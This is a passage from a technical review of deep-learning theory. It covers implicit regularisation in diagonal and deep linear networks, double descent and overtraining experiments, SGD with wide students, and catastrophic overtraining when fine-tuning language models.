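K + (η²d_ℓ/P²) K yᵀyK, with d_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6.

The added matrix has rank one and depends on the labels. It is stronger in higher layers, since d_ℓ is 1 in the first layer, 5 in the second and 14 in the third.

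The predictions of the student trained on the new features are those of the ordinary student with weight decay, multiplied by a constant c that is at least 1. Without weight decay, c equals 1 and the step has no effect. For c to be noticeably larger than 1, η²d_ℓ must be comparable to N. With 1,000 inputs, this requires a step size of about 32 in the first layer but only 1.6 in the tenth.

Multiplying by c can help because weight decay shrinks the weight along every direction. With γ = 1, it keeps 91% of the weight along a strong direction with λ = 10 and 33% along a weak one with λ = 0.5. Multiplying by c = 1.1 raises these to 100% and 37%. A student can then use a stronger penalty against noise without losing the part of the rule along the strong direction.

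Bhandarkar and Hanin used the same kind of data as in the final-error formula, but with label noise of variance σ_ε². For α below 1, they proved that one step can beat even the best weight decay on the raw inputs if

(1 + αh)²/(h(1 + h)(1 − α)²) < cos²θ/σ_ε² < (1 + αh)³/(h(1 + h)(1 − α)³).

At α = 0.2 and h = 10, a ratio cos²θ/σ_ε² between 0.13 and 0.48 is enough for one step to help, though one step may also help outside this range. As the strong direction gets stronger, the lower limit falls toward α²/(1 − α)² and the upper limit grows without bound.

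On inputs with equal variance in all directions, no step size or penalty gives a lower error than the best weight decay alone. The same holds if the strong direction is at right angles to the teacher. This fits the earlier result that γ = 1/SNR is optimal for such inputs, so making that student's weights larger can only add error. On other data the step does lower the error, but it changes only the constant c, so one could obtain the same student by fitting a shallow network with weight decay and rescaling its output.

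### A separate path for each input

Every hidden unit of a fully connected network receives all the inputs, so nothing in its structure favours one input over another. A diagonal network does have such a preference. In its simplest form, input i passes through a hidden unit of its own, with one weight into the unit and one out of it. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a version with two units per input, whose weight vector is

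w = a² − b²,

with the squares taken component by component. The pair allows negative weights. It also lets the network start with an output of exactly zero, by setting a = b, without getting stuck at a saddle point.

If all components of a and b start at the value a₀, gradient flow has a simple solution. The rate of change of each component of a is proportional to that component, so a grows exponentially while b shrinks by the same factor, or the reverse. This gives

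w_i = 2a₀² sinh(2g_i),

where g is a weighted sum of the training inputs. In a shallow student that starts from zero, w itself is such a sum. Here the sum passes through the function sinh, which is nearly a straight line for small arguments and exponential for large ones.

Suppose the only training example has input (1, 2) and label 2, so the student's weights must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. The components of g are then in the ratio 1 to 2. If a₀ is large, sinh stays in its linear range, so w₂ = 2w₁ and the student ends at (0.4, 0.8), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. If a₀ is tiny, sinh must be very large to produce weights of ordinary size. In that case w₂ becomes far larger than w₁, and the student ends near (0, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

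Woodworth and colleagues proved that for every a₀ the fully trained network minimises

Q(w) = a₀² Σ q(w_i/a₀²), with q(x) = 2 − √(4 + x²) + x arcsinh(x/2),

among all weight vectors that fit the data. For weights much smaller than a₀², Q is close to Σ w_i²/(4a₀²). For weights much larger than a₀², it is close to Σ |w_i| log(|w_i|/a₀²), which is nearly proportional to the sum of absolute values when a₀ is tiny. The initial weights thus determine which penalty the student behaves as if it had.

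The two limits correspond to the lazy and rich regimes that researchers use to explain grokking. When a₀ is large, a and b change only slightly, so w is close to 2a₀ times the difference between their changes. When a₀ is tiny, some weights grow by a large factor and others stay negligible, so the student relies on only some of the inputs.

The solution found by lazy training also depends on the relative sizes of the initial weights. If the first input's weights start three times as large as the second's, the lazy solution of w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 moves from (0.4, 0.8) to about (1.4, 0.3), while the rich solution remains (0, 1).

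### How small is small enough?

A moderate a₀ is enough to get close to the lazy limit. For a solution of length 1, an a₀ of about 7 guarantees a squared length within 10% of the minimum. Getting close to the rich limit can require a far more extreme a₀, because Q contains a₀ only inside a logarithm. Woodworth and colleagues could guarantee a nearly minimal sum of absolute values only for an a₀ exponentially small in the number of weights, and they showed that some problems do require an extremely small a₀.

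The difficulty appears when two inputs are almost equally useful. Suppose the example has input (1, 1.1) and label 1.1. The smallest sum of absolute values is at (0, 1), but (1.1, 0) is only slightly worse. The table also includes a network with three layers, w = a³ − b³, for which Woodworth and colleagues derived a similar formula:

| Initial value a₀ | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.55) | (0.50, 0.55) |
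| 0.1 | (0.42, 0.62) | (0.15, 0.86) |
| 0.01 | (0.32, 0.71) | (0.001, 0.999) |
| 0.000001 | (0.08, 0.93) | (0.000, 1.000) |

With two layers, reducing a₀ from 0.01 to one millionth still leaves a weight of 0.08 on the first input. With three layers, 0.01 is already small enough. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the two limits are the same at every depth, but that with three or more layers the required a₀ shrinks only as a power of the problem's size, so training can reach the small-weight solution from initial weights of reasonable size.

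An explicit penalty would act differently, since weight decay on the separate weights of a D-layer diagonal network amounts to penalising the sum of |w_i|^(2/D), which favours sparse solutions more strongly with each added layer. Gradient descent also doesn't generally find the solution closest to its starting weights. The closest solution has the same two limits, but approaches the smallest sum of absolute values much sooner as a₀ decreases.

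### Sparse rules

The preference for a small sum of absolute values lowers the test error if only a few inputs matter. In their sparse-regression experiment, Woodworth and colleagues used fewer examples than inputs, and drew the inputs from a Gaussian with variance 1. They gave the teacher r non-zero weights, each 1/√r, so its weight vector had length 1, and added noise of variance 0.01 to the labels. They trained the diagonal network until it fitted every label, noise included, and repeated this for different values of a₀.

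The test error fell as a₀ decreased. In the rich limit, a number of examples proportional to r log N is enough to generalise well, whereas the lazy solution requires a number proportional to N. All these students fit their training data perfectly, so the difference comes entirely from implicit regularisation.

For each number of examples, Woodworth and colleagues also recorded the largest a₀ that kept the error on new inputs below 0.025. When the number of examples was close to the minimum needed in the rich limit, a₀ had to be extremely small. With slightly more data, much larger values worked, and deeper diagonal networks could start from larger weights than those with two layers. Very small values slow training here too, because the network takes longer to leave the saddle point at zero. Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend using the largest initial weights with which the network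 still generalises well.

The advantage depends on the rule being sparse in the inputs themselves. Rotating the input space would generally turn a rule with three non-zero weights into one that involves every input, and the diagonal network's bias toward sparse weights would no longer help. A fully connected network started from tiny weights would reach the same test error before and after the rotation.

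### Low rank and the limits of norms

Fully connected layers do change the solution in a related problem, matrix completion, where the task is to fill in the missing entries of a matrix from the known ones. The student represents the matrix as a product W_D ⋯ W_1, so it is a deep linear network, and each training example is one known entry. Many matrices fit the known entries, so the student can succeed only if training favors the right kind, usually those of low rank. Training could not favor low rank in a network with a single output, since its weight vector always has rank one.

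Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that a product of two matrices, trained from tiny initial weights in small steps, converges to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, so minimizing it would be the counterpart of minimizing the sum of absolute values in a diagonal network. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019), Arora, Hu and colleagues tested the conjecture on random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. They used products of two, three and four full-sized matrices and initial weights with standard deviation 0.001.

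With many known entries, networks of all depths recovered the matrix, as did minimising the nuclear norm directly. With few, the networks with three and four layers were much more accurate than the one with two. All the networks' solutions had a higher nuclear norm than the minimum but a lower effective rank, a measure of how many singular values are substantial. This trade-off was stronger in the deeper networks.

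Replacing the nuclear norm with a different norm would not fix the conjecture. One alternative is the sum of the singular values raised to a power below 1, which approximates the rank more closely. Arora and colleagues proved that when the measurement matrices commute, the nuclear norm correctly describes the network's solution at every depth. They also constructed examples of this case where the solution is not even a local minimum of the alternative. Since the nuclear norm fails when few entries are known and the alternatives fail in the commuting case, they suspect that no single norm describes which solutions gradient descent finds.

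They offered an account of the training process instead. In a product of D matrices with balanced layers, a singular value σ changes at a rate proportional to

D σ^(2−2/D),

multiplied by how strongly the training error pushes it. If two singular values of 1 and 0.01 are pushed equally hard, the smaller one grows 100 times more slowly with two layers, about 460 times more slowly with three and 1,000 times more slowly with four. A few singular values can then fit the known entries before the others have grown. Arora and colleagues observed this pattern for random matrices and for a table of film ratings, MovieLens 100K. Smaller initial weights strengthened the preference for low rank with two layers but made no visible difference with three, much as in the diagonal network.

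The kind of training depends on width as well as initial scale. Woodworth and colleagues considered a product of two matrices with k hidden units and independent random initial weights of standard deviation a₀. The entries of the product start with a size of about a₀²√k, because the contributions of the hidden units partly cancel. The kind of training is determined by a₀²k, which is larger by a factor of √k. With 10,000 hidden units and a₀ = 0.03, the entries start near 0.09 but a₀²k is 9, so training is lazy even though the network's output is close to zero.

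They proved this for commuting measurements and found the same transition in matrix-completion experiments, where the measurements don't commute. When the initial product was well below 1/√k, the network nearly minimised the nuclear norm and recovered the missing entries. When the product was well above 1/√k, the network behaved like a shallow student, which needs a constant fraction of all the entries to recover the rest. A small initial output is therefore not enough to put a wide network in the rich regime.

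## Tests on nonlinear networks and real data

A wide network in the lazy regime behaves almost like a linear model, so the linear results should carry over to it. But most practical networks have nonlinear units and features that change during training. Advani and Saxe worked up to this case by training only the output layer of a ReLU network, then both layers, and finally using images instead of artificial data.

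### A fixed layer of ReLU units

In the artificial task, the teacher had 15 inputs, one hidden layer of 30 ReLU units and random weights. It labelled 300 random inputs, with noise at an SNR of 1. The students had between 1 and 16,326 hidden units. Their first-layer weights were random and fixed, so gradient descent trained only the output weights. Advani and Saxe averaged the results at each size over 50 random seeds.

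Overtraining was worst near 300 hidden units, where the student has as many trainable weights as there are examples. When training was stopped at the best moment, the error kept falling as students grew, up to the largest, which had 54 times as many hidden units as there were examples and about 544 times as many as the teacher (the paper prints 344). After very long training, the best student had only about 60 hidden units.

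This student is still linear in the weights it trains, so the mode-by-mode solution applies, with hidden activities in place of inputs. The Marchenko-Pastur law might not have held, because it assumes independent inputs and the activities of ReLU units that share 15 inputs are correlated. To check this, Advani and Saxe computed the eigenvalues for a larger case with 100 inputs and 1,000 examples. About 100 of them formed a separate cluster far from zero. The small eigenvalues, which matter most for overtraining, roughly followed a rescaled Marchenko-Pastur curve. The spectrum had a gap above zero with 500 or 2,000 hidden units, but not with 1,000.

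### Training both layers

When both layers train, each hidden unit has 15 input weights and one output weight. The number of weights then equals the number of examples at about 19 hidden units instead of 300, and the peak in overtraining moved to about that size. This test is the most convincing because counting weights gave the peak's position in advance and the student was no longer linear in its weights.

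With early stopping, very large students again did well, including one with 34,430 hidden units. Without early stopping, the best size was about 5 hidden units. At the peak, the test error levelled off at a high value, but in the linear student and the student with a fixed first layer it kept growing.

Advani and Saxe ran the test on real data with 1,024 images of handwritten 7s and 9s from the MNIST collection. Networks with one hidden layer learned to output +1 for one digit and −1 for the other. Overtraining was again worst in networks of intermediate size, and the largest networks did best, even at the end of training.

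These runs are weaker evidence than the runs on artificial data. They lasted 5,000 epochs, compared with 75,000 to 150,000 in the other experiments, so noise had little time to build up along the slow directions. They also covered only a narrow range of sizes beyond the expected peak, which should lie at 1,024 hidden units when the first layer is fixed, because the largest network had 1,740.

### What a network cannot represent acts like noise

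Real images have no teacher network, and a student may be unable to represent the true rule. Advani and Saxe handled this by splitting the test error of a student with a fixed first layer into three parts.

Let w* be the output weights with the lowest possible test error for the given hidden layer. Let Φ be the matrix of hidden activities, with one column per training example. The training labels are then w*Φ + e, where e contains everything that w* gets wrong. Long training from zero output weights leads to

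w = w*ΦΦ⁺ + eΦ⁺.

The matrix ΦΦ⁺ keeps the part of w* that lies in directions the examples reach and removes the rest. The test error therefore consists of:

- the approximation error, which even w* makes on new inputs,
- the null-space error, from the part of w* in the frozen subspace,
- the overfitting error, from the weights eΦ⁺ that fit e.

The overfitting error depends on e in the same way whether e comes from random noise or from a hidden layer that is too simple for the rule. To test how far this equivalence holds, Advani and Saxe trained students on 50 noiseless examples from a teacher with 20 ReLU units. They then replaced the labels with those of a rule the student could represent and added Gaussian noise whose variance equaled the approximation and null-space errors combined. The test error was about the same, so a network can show the error peak even when every label is correct.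 Hastie and colleagues had found the same equivalence for missing inputs in linear regression, and here it holds approximately for missing nonlinear features.

The split also explains why the best size depends on the noise. Widening the hidden layer reduces the approximation error but not the true label noise, which adds to e. With 50 examples and clean labels, a student with 200 hidden units had a lower final error than one with 10, but with noisy labels its larger overfitting error outweighed this advantage. This is consistent with the main experiment, where a small student was best after long training at an SNR of 1.

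### Random labels and complexity bounds

Zhang and colleagues had shown that standard image networks can fit completely random labels. This seemed hard to reconcile with the networks' good performance on real labels, since one might expect a network that can memorise anything to memorise real data too.

Advani and Saxe trained students of the same sizes, with a fixed first layer, at SNRs of 0.01 and 10. At 0.01, where the labels are almost random, every student with more than 300 hidden units could fit them completely, but none generalised well, even with the best stopping time. At 10, the largest student had the lowest test error, and early stopping hardly improved it. So being able to fit noise does little harm if the labels contain little noise. Advani and Saxe suggest that successful networks usually work with high-SNR data and more weights than examples. That is plausible for carefully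 labelled images, but they did not measure the SNR of any real dataset.

The same puzzle arises with Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Assign each of the P training inputs a random sign σ_i = ±1, and find the function h in the class that matches the signs best. The complexity is the average of this best match over many draws:

R = average of max_h (1/P) Σ σ_i h(x_i).

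With high probability, the gap between test and training error is at most 2R plus a term that shrinks with P. A student with more hidden units than examples can fit any set of signs, so R is close to 1. The bound is then about 2, which is uninformative because a classification error rate cannot exceed 1.

A finer bound for a student with H hidden ReLU units uses the size of its weights:

R ≤ B₁B₂C √(H/P),

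where B₁ limits the length of each hidden unit's input weights, B₂ the length of the output weights and C the length of the inputs. If B₁ and B₂ stay fixed, the bound grows with H. In the experiments, however, overtraining decreased once H exceeded P.

Advani and Saxe obtained the right trend by calculating how large the output weights can become during training. If they start at zero, no weight along a mode can exceed |s̃|/λ, where λ is an eigenvalue of the hidden activities' correlation matrix (after dividing the activities by √H) and s̃ is the correlation between the labels and the activities along that mode. At most min(P, H) modes change at all. Inserting this limit for B₂ gives

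R ≤ B₁C · (max|s̃|/λ_min) · √(min(P, H)/P).

When H exceeds P, the square root stays at 1 but the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, λ_min, grows, so the bound falls. The bound is still not an accurate prediction of the error, and it limits only the gap between training and test error, so it doesn't imply that the widest student has the lowest test error.

### When larger students do worse

Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, found cases in which extra width increases test error even without overtraining. They trained student networks by stochastic gradient descent, using each example only once. The teacher network had M hidden units and the student had K ≥ M. Because the steps had a finite size η, the noise on each new label kept disturbing the weights, and the test error settled above its minimum.

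The effect of adding hidden units depended on the activation function and on which layers the student trained:

| Hidden units | Only the first layer trained | Both layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | error rises with K | error stays constant |
| ReLU | error rises with K | error stays constant |
| Sigmoidal | error rises with K | error falls with K |

For sigmoidal units with all output weights fixed at 1 and small steps, the final error is

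(ησ_ε²/2π)(K − M + M/√3).

The error here is half the student's mean squared distance from the noiseless teacher. When the teacher has four units, a student with eight units ends with 2.7 times the error of a student with four. The extra units aren't needed to match the teacher, but they still respond to the noise.

In the linear case, the harm comes entirely from the step size. The student's total weight vector is the sum of the weight vectors of its K hidden units. Each example moves all of them in the same direction, so the sum moves K times as far as a single unit would. The final error is

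ηKσ_ε²/(4 − 2ηK),

exactly that of a single unit with step size ηK. With output weights of 1/K instead of 1, the effective step size is η/K, and the error falls as the student grows. For sigmoidal units, reducing the step size helps less. With η = 1/K and output weights of 1, the error still rose with K before it levelled off.

Training both layers lets a sigmoidal student use its surplus units. Several of them learn the same teacher unit, and their output weights add up to the teacher's, so the student averages several noisy estimates. When the teacher has one unit and the learning steps are small, the error falls as 1/K. Linear and ReLU units do not specialise in this way.

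Goldt and colleagues also simulated training on fixed datasets, again with only the first layer trained. Nonlinear students did best with as many hidden units as the teacher when there were 50 examples per input dimension, but larger students did best when there were only 4. Linear students did best with one hidden unit in both cases. Like Advani and Saxe's results, these show that extra units help nonlinear students when data are scarce, but they also show that larger networks do not always generalise better.

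### Learning first and overfitting later

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, developed an approximate theory of overtraining in nonlinear networks with both layers trained. Their network averages the outputs of m hidden units:

ŷ = (1/m) Σ a_i g(w_i·x).

Each w_i has length 1, and g is a nonlinear activation. The labels follow a single-index model, y = φ(u·x) + ε, so they depend on the d-dimensional input only along one direction u, possibly nonlinearly. The data ratio α = P/(md) stays fixed, so a wider network receives more examples.

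Montanari and Urbani used dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered materials. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the method replaces the coupled equations for all the weights with a random process for one representative neuron, which depends on correlated noise and on the neuron's own past. They also approximated the network's errors on the training examples by Gaussian random functions. The resulting curves agreed well with stochastic gradient descent on actual two-layer networks.

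If the output weights a_i start at a size independent of m, training has three stages:

- At times of order 1, the hidden units turn towards u, and the training and test errors fall together.
- Between times of order 1 and order m, the test error changes little while the output weights grow.
- From times of order m, the network fits the noise. The training error falls to zero and the test error rises.

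During the last stage, the hidden units' weights also become less aligned with u. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. The final test error is the same as that of a kernel method whose features do not depend on the data.

A rough estimate shows why fitting noise takes much longer than learning the rule. To represent the rule, the hidden units can all point in similar directions, so their contributions add up and output weights of order 1 are enough. To fit unrelated noise on many labels, the hidden units have to point in different directions, and their contributions mostly cancel. Their average is then only about a/√m, so the output weights must grow to order √m. In the theory, the output weights grow like t/√m when the labels are pure noise, so they reach this size at t ≈ m.

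This delay before overfitting grows in proportion to the network's width, whereas the shallow linear student's best stopping time, at a fixed α and SNR, doesn't depend on the number of weights. Early stopping should therefore be easier in wide nonlinear networks than the linear solution suggests, provided the dataset grows with the network.

The result also depends on small initial weights. If the output weights start at order √m, the network quickly learns the best linear approximation to the rule and then fits noise without ever learning u. Small initial weights are also better in the linear theory, but the harm from large weights is different here because they prevent the network from learning the right feature.

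Montanari and Urbani proved only part of this account. One theorem guarantees a small gap between training and test error for times much shorter than m^(1/4). For a network with 10,000 hidden units, this covers times up to about 10, ignoring constants, while the approximate theory predicts overfitting at a time of about 10,000. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (2026) continues this work for stochastic gradient descent.

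### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

Language models are usually trained on most of their pretraining text only once, so they have little chance to overtrain in the sense used so far. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, describe a different problem, which they call catastrophic overtraining. Longer pretraining keeps improving the pretrained model but can worsen the model that results from fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a task.

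Their main example is OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They took versions saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (word pieces) scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. These are averages over three fine-tuning runs. With the same methods, a model with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

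All the OLMo-1B versions came from one pretraining run with a falling learning rate (step size), so later versions had seen more text but had also trained with smaller steps. To separate the effects of more text and smaller steps, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. Adding a fixed amount of random noise to the weights did more damage the longer a model had pretrained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. When they tuned that rate for each model, the harm from longer pretraining remained on some tasks and disappeared on others.

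They explained this sensitivity with a two-layer linear network that has d inputs and d outputs. It learns a noiseless rule from unlimited data, so there is no noise to overfit. From small initial weights, it learns the rule's modes one at a time, strongest first. Now add independent noise of variance v to every weight. Each layer multiplies the noise in the other, and with balanced layers this raises the expected squared error by 2dv times the sum of the learned strengths, plus a constant. Learning a mode of strength s therefore changes the error of the disturbed network by

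2dvs − s² = s(2dv − s).

With d = 100 and v = 0.0025, the threshold 2dv is 0.5. Learning a mode of strength 2 lowers the disturbed network's error by 3, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. The network learns weak modes last, so pretraining lowers the disturbed network's error at first and later raises it, even though the undisturbed network improves throughout.

For fine-tuning, Springer and colleagues gave the second task the same input and output directions but different strengths. In the ideal case, modes that pretraining has not reached stay at zero, and fine-tuning moves every other mode from its old strength s to a new one, s′. Learning a mode during pretraining then changes the final error on the original task by

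(s′ − s)² − s² = s′(s′ − 2s).

Longer pretraining therefore does harm if the remaining modes need to be more than twice as strong in the new task as in the old one. The theorem that catastrophic overtraining is inevitable without regularisation assumes a condition of this kind, so it does not apply to every pair of tasks. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained network delays the harm but also makes the network worse at the new task.

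In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) emphasize the learning rate more. They measured sharpness (the curvature of the error surface) by adding random noise to a model's weights and seeing how much its predictions changed, much like Springer and colleagues' sensitivity test. In two models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining and then fell, sharpness was flat at first and rose steeply as the learning rate fell. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, the loss of general abilities after fine-tuning increased at the same point.

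A two-layer diagonal linear network started with the features of one task and then learned another task that shared only some of them. Large training steps erased many of the old features that the new task did not need, while small steps preserved more of them. Four language models with about a billion parameters behaved similarly. At the same training error on the new data, fine-tuning with higher learning rates had removed more of their general abilities.

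Both papers report that sensitivity increases during pretraining, but they explain it differently. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the role of the falling learning rate is correlational. In Springer and colleagues' small models, the learning rate always fell to zero, so its final value cannot explain why longer training made them more sensitive. But longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of training length from that of the learning rate. Each group found a linear network in which its preferred explanation holds. Such a network can show that a mechanism is possible, but it does not establish that the same mechanism causes the sensitivity of language models.

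### How much can solvable models explain?

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and they count solvable models among five lines of evidence for it. They note that deep linear networks share several features with nonlinear ones, including saddle points, abrupt transitions during training, a strong dependence on initial weights and a tendency to learn simple parts of a task before complex ones. They add that any complete theory of deep learning would have to include the solvable cases, so the solutions to those cases could serve as starting points for it.

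The strongest objection is that a linear network cannot represent a nonlinear feature. Suppose two inputs are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product, x₁x₂. Neither input is correlated with the label, so the best linear prediction is always zero. For a linear student, the entire rule acts as noise, and more data or layers do not help. Two ReLU units and a constant can compute the label exactly, since x₁x₂ = |x₁ + x₂| − 1. Linear theory can describe what happens once a network has a useful nonlinear feature, but not how the network learns it.

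One response, described by Simon and colleagues, is to replace the network with its first-order expansion around the initial weights. This makes the model linear in its weights but not necessarily in its inputs, so the equations of linear regression apply even though the features can be nonlinear, unlike those of a deep linear network. The approximation accurately predicts test error for some networks and reproduces double descent. But it keeps the features fixed, whereas a deep linear network learns them, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that linearised models often overestimate how many examples a network needs.

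The best approximation for a practical network may depend on how it is trained. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning of language models is nearly linear in the weights. Experiments by Rofin and colleagues suggest that the linear approximation is more accurate at low learning rates, where internal features changed less for the same improvement in training error.

Linear models also do not always give a single prediction to test. In Goldt and colleagues' experiments, widening a linear student raised, lowered or did not change its error, depending on which layers it trained and how its output weights were scaled. A researcher who chooses the linear model after seeing the nonlinear result can therefore find agreement too easily. Advani and Saxe's ReLU experiments are less vulnerable to this problem because the theory predicted where the error would peak, and the peak moved as expected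 when the number of trainable weights changed.

Researchers are also solving models that are nonlinear in both inputs and weights, such as single-index models and two-layer networks with quadratic activations. In some of these, networks that learn features provably need fewer examples than kernel methods. Simon and colleagues note that each model captures only part of nonlinear learning and that no common framework yet connects them.
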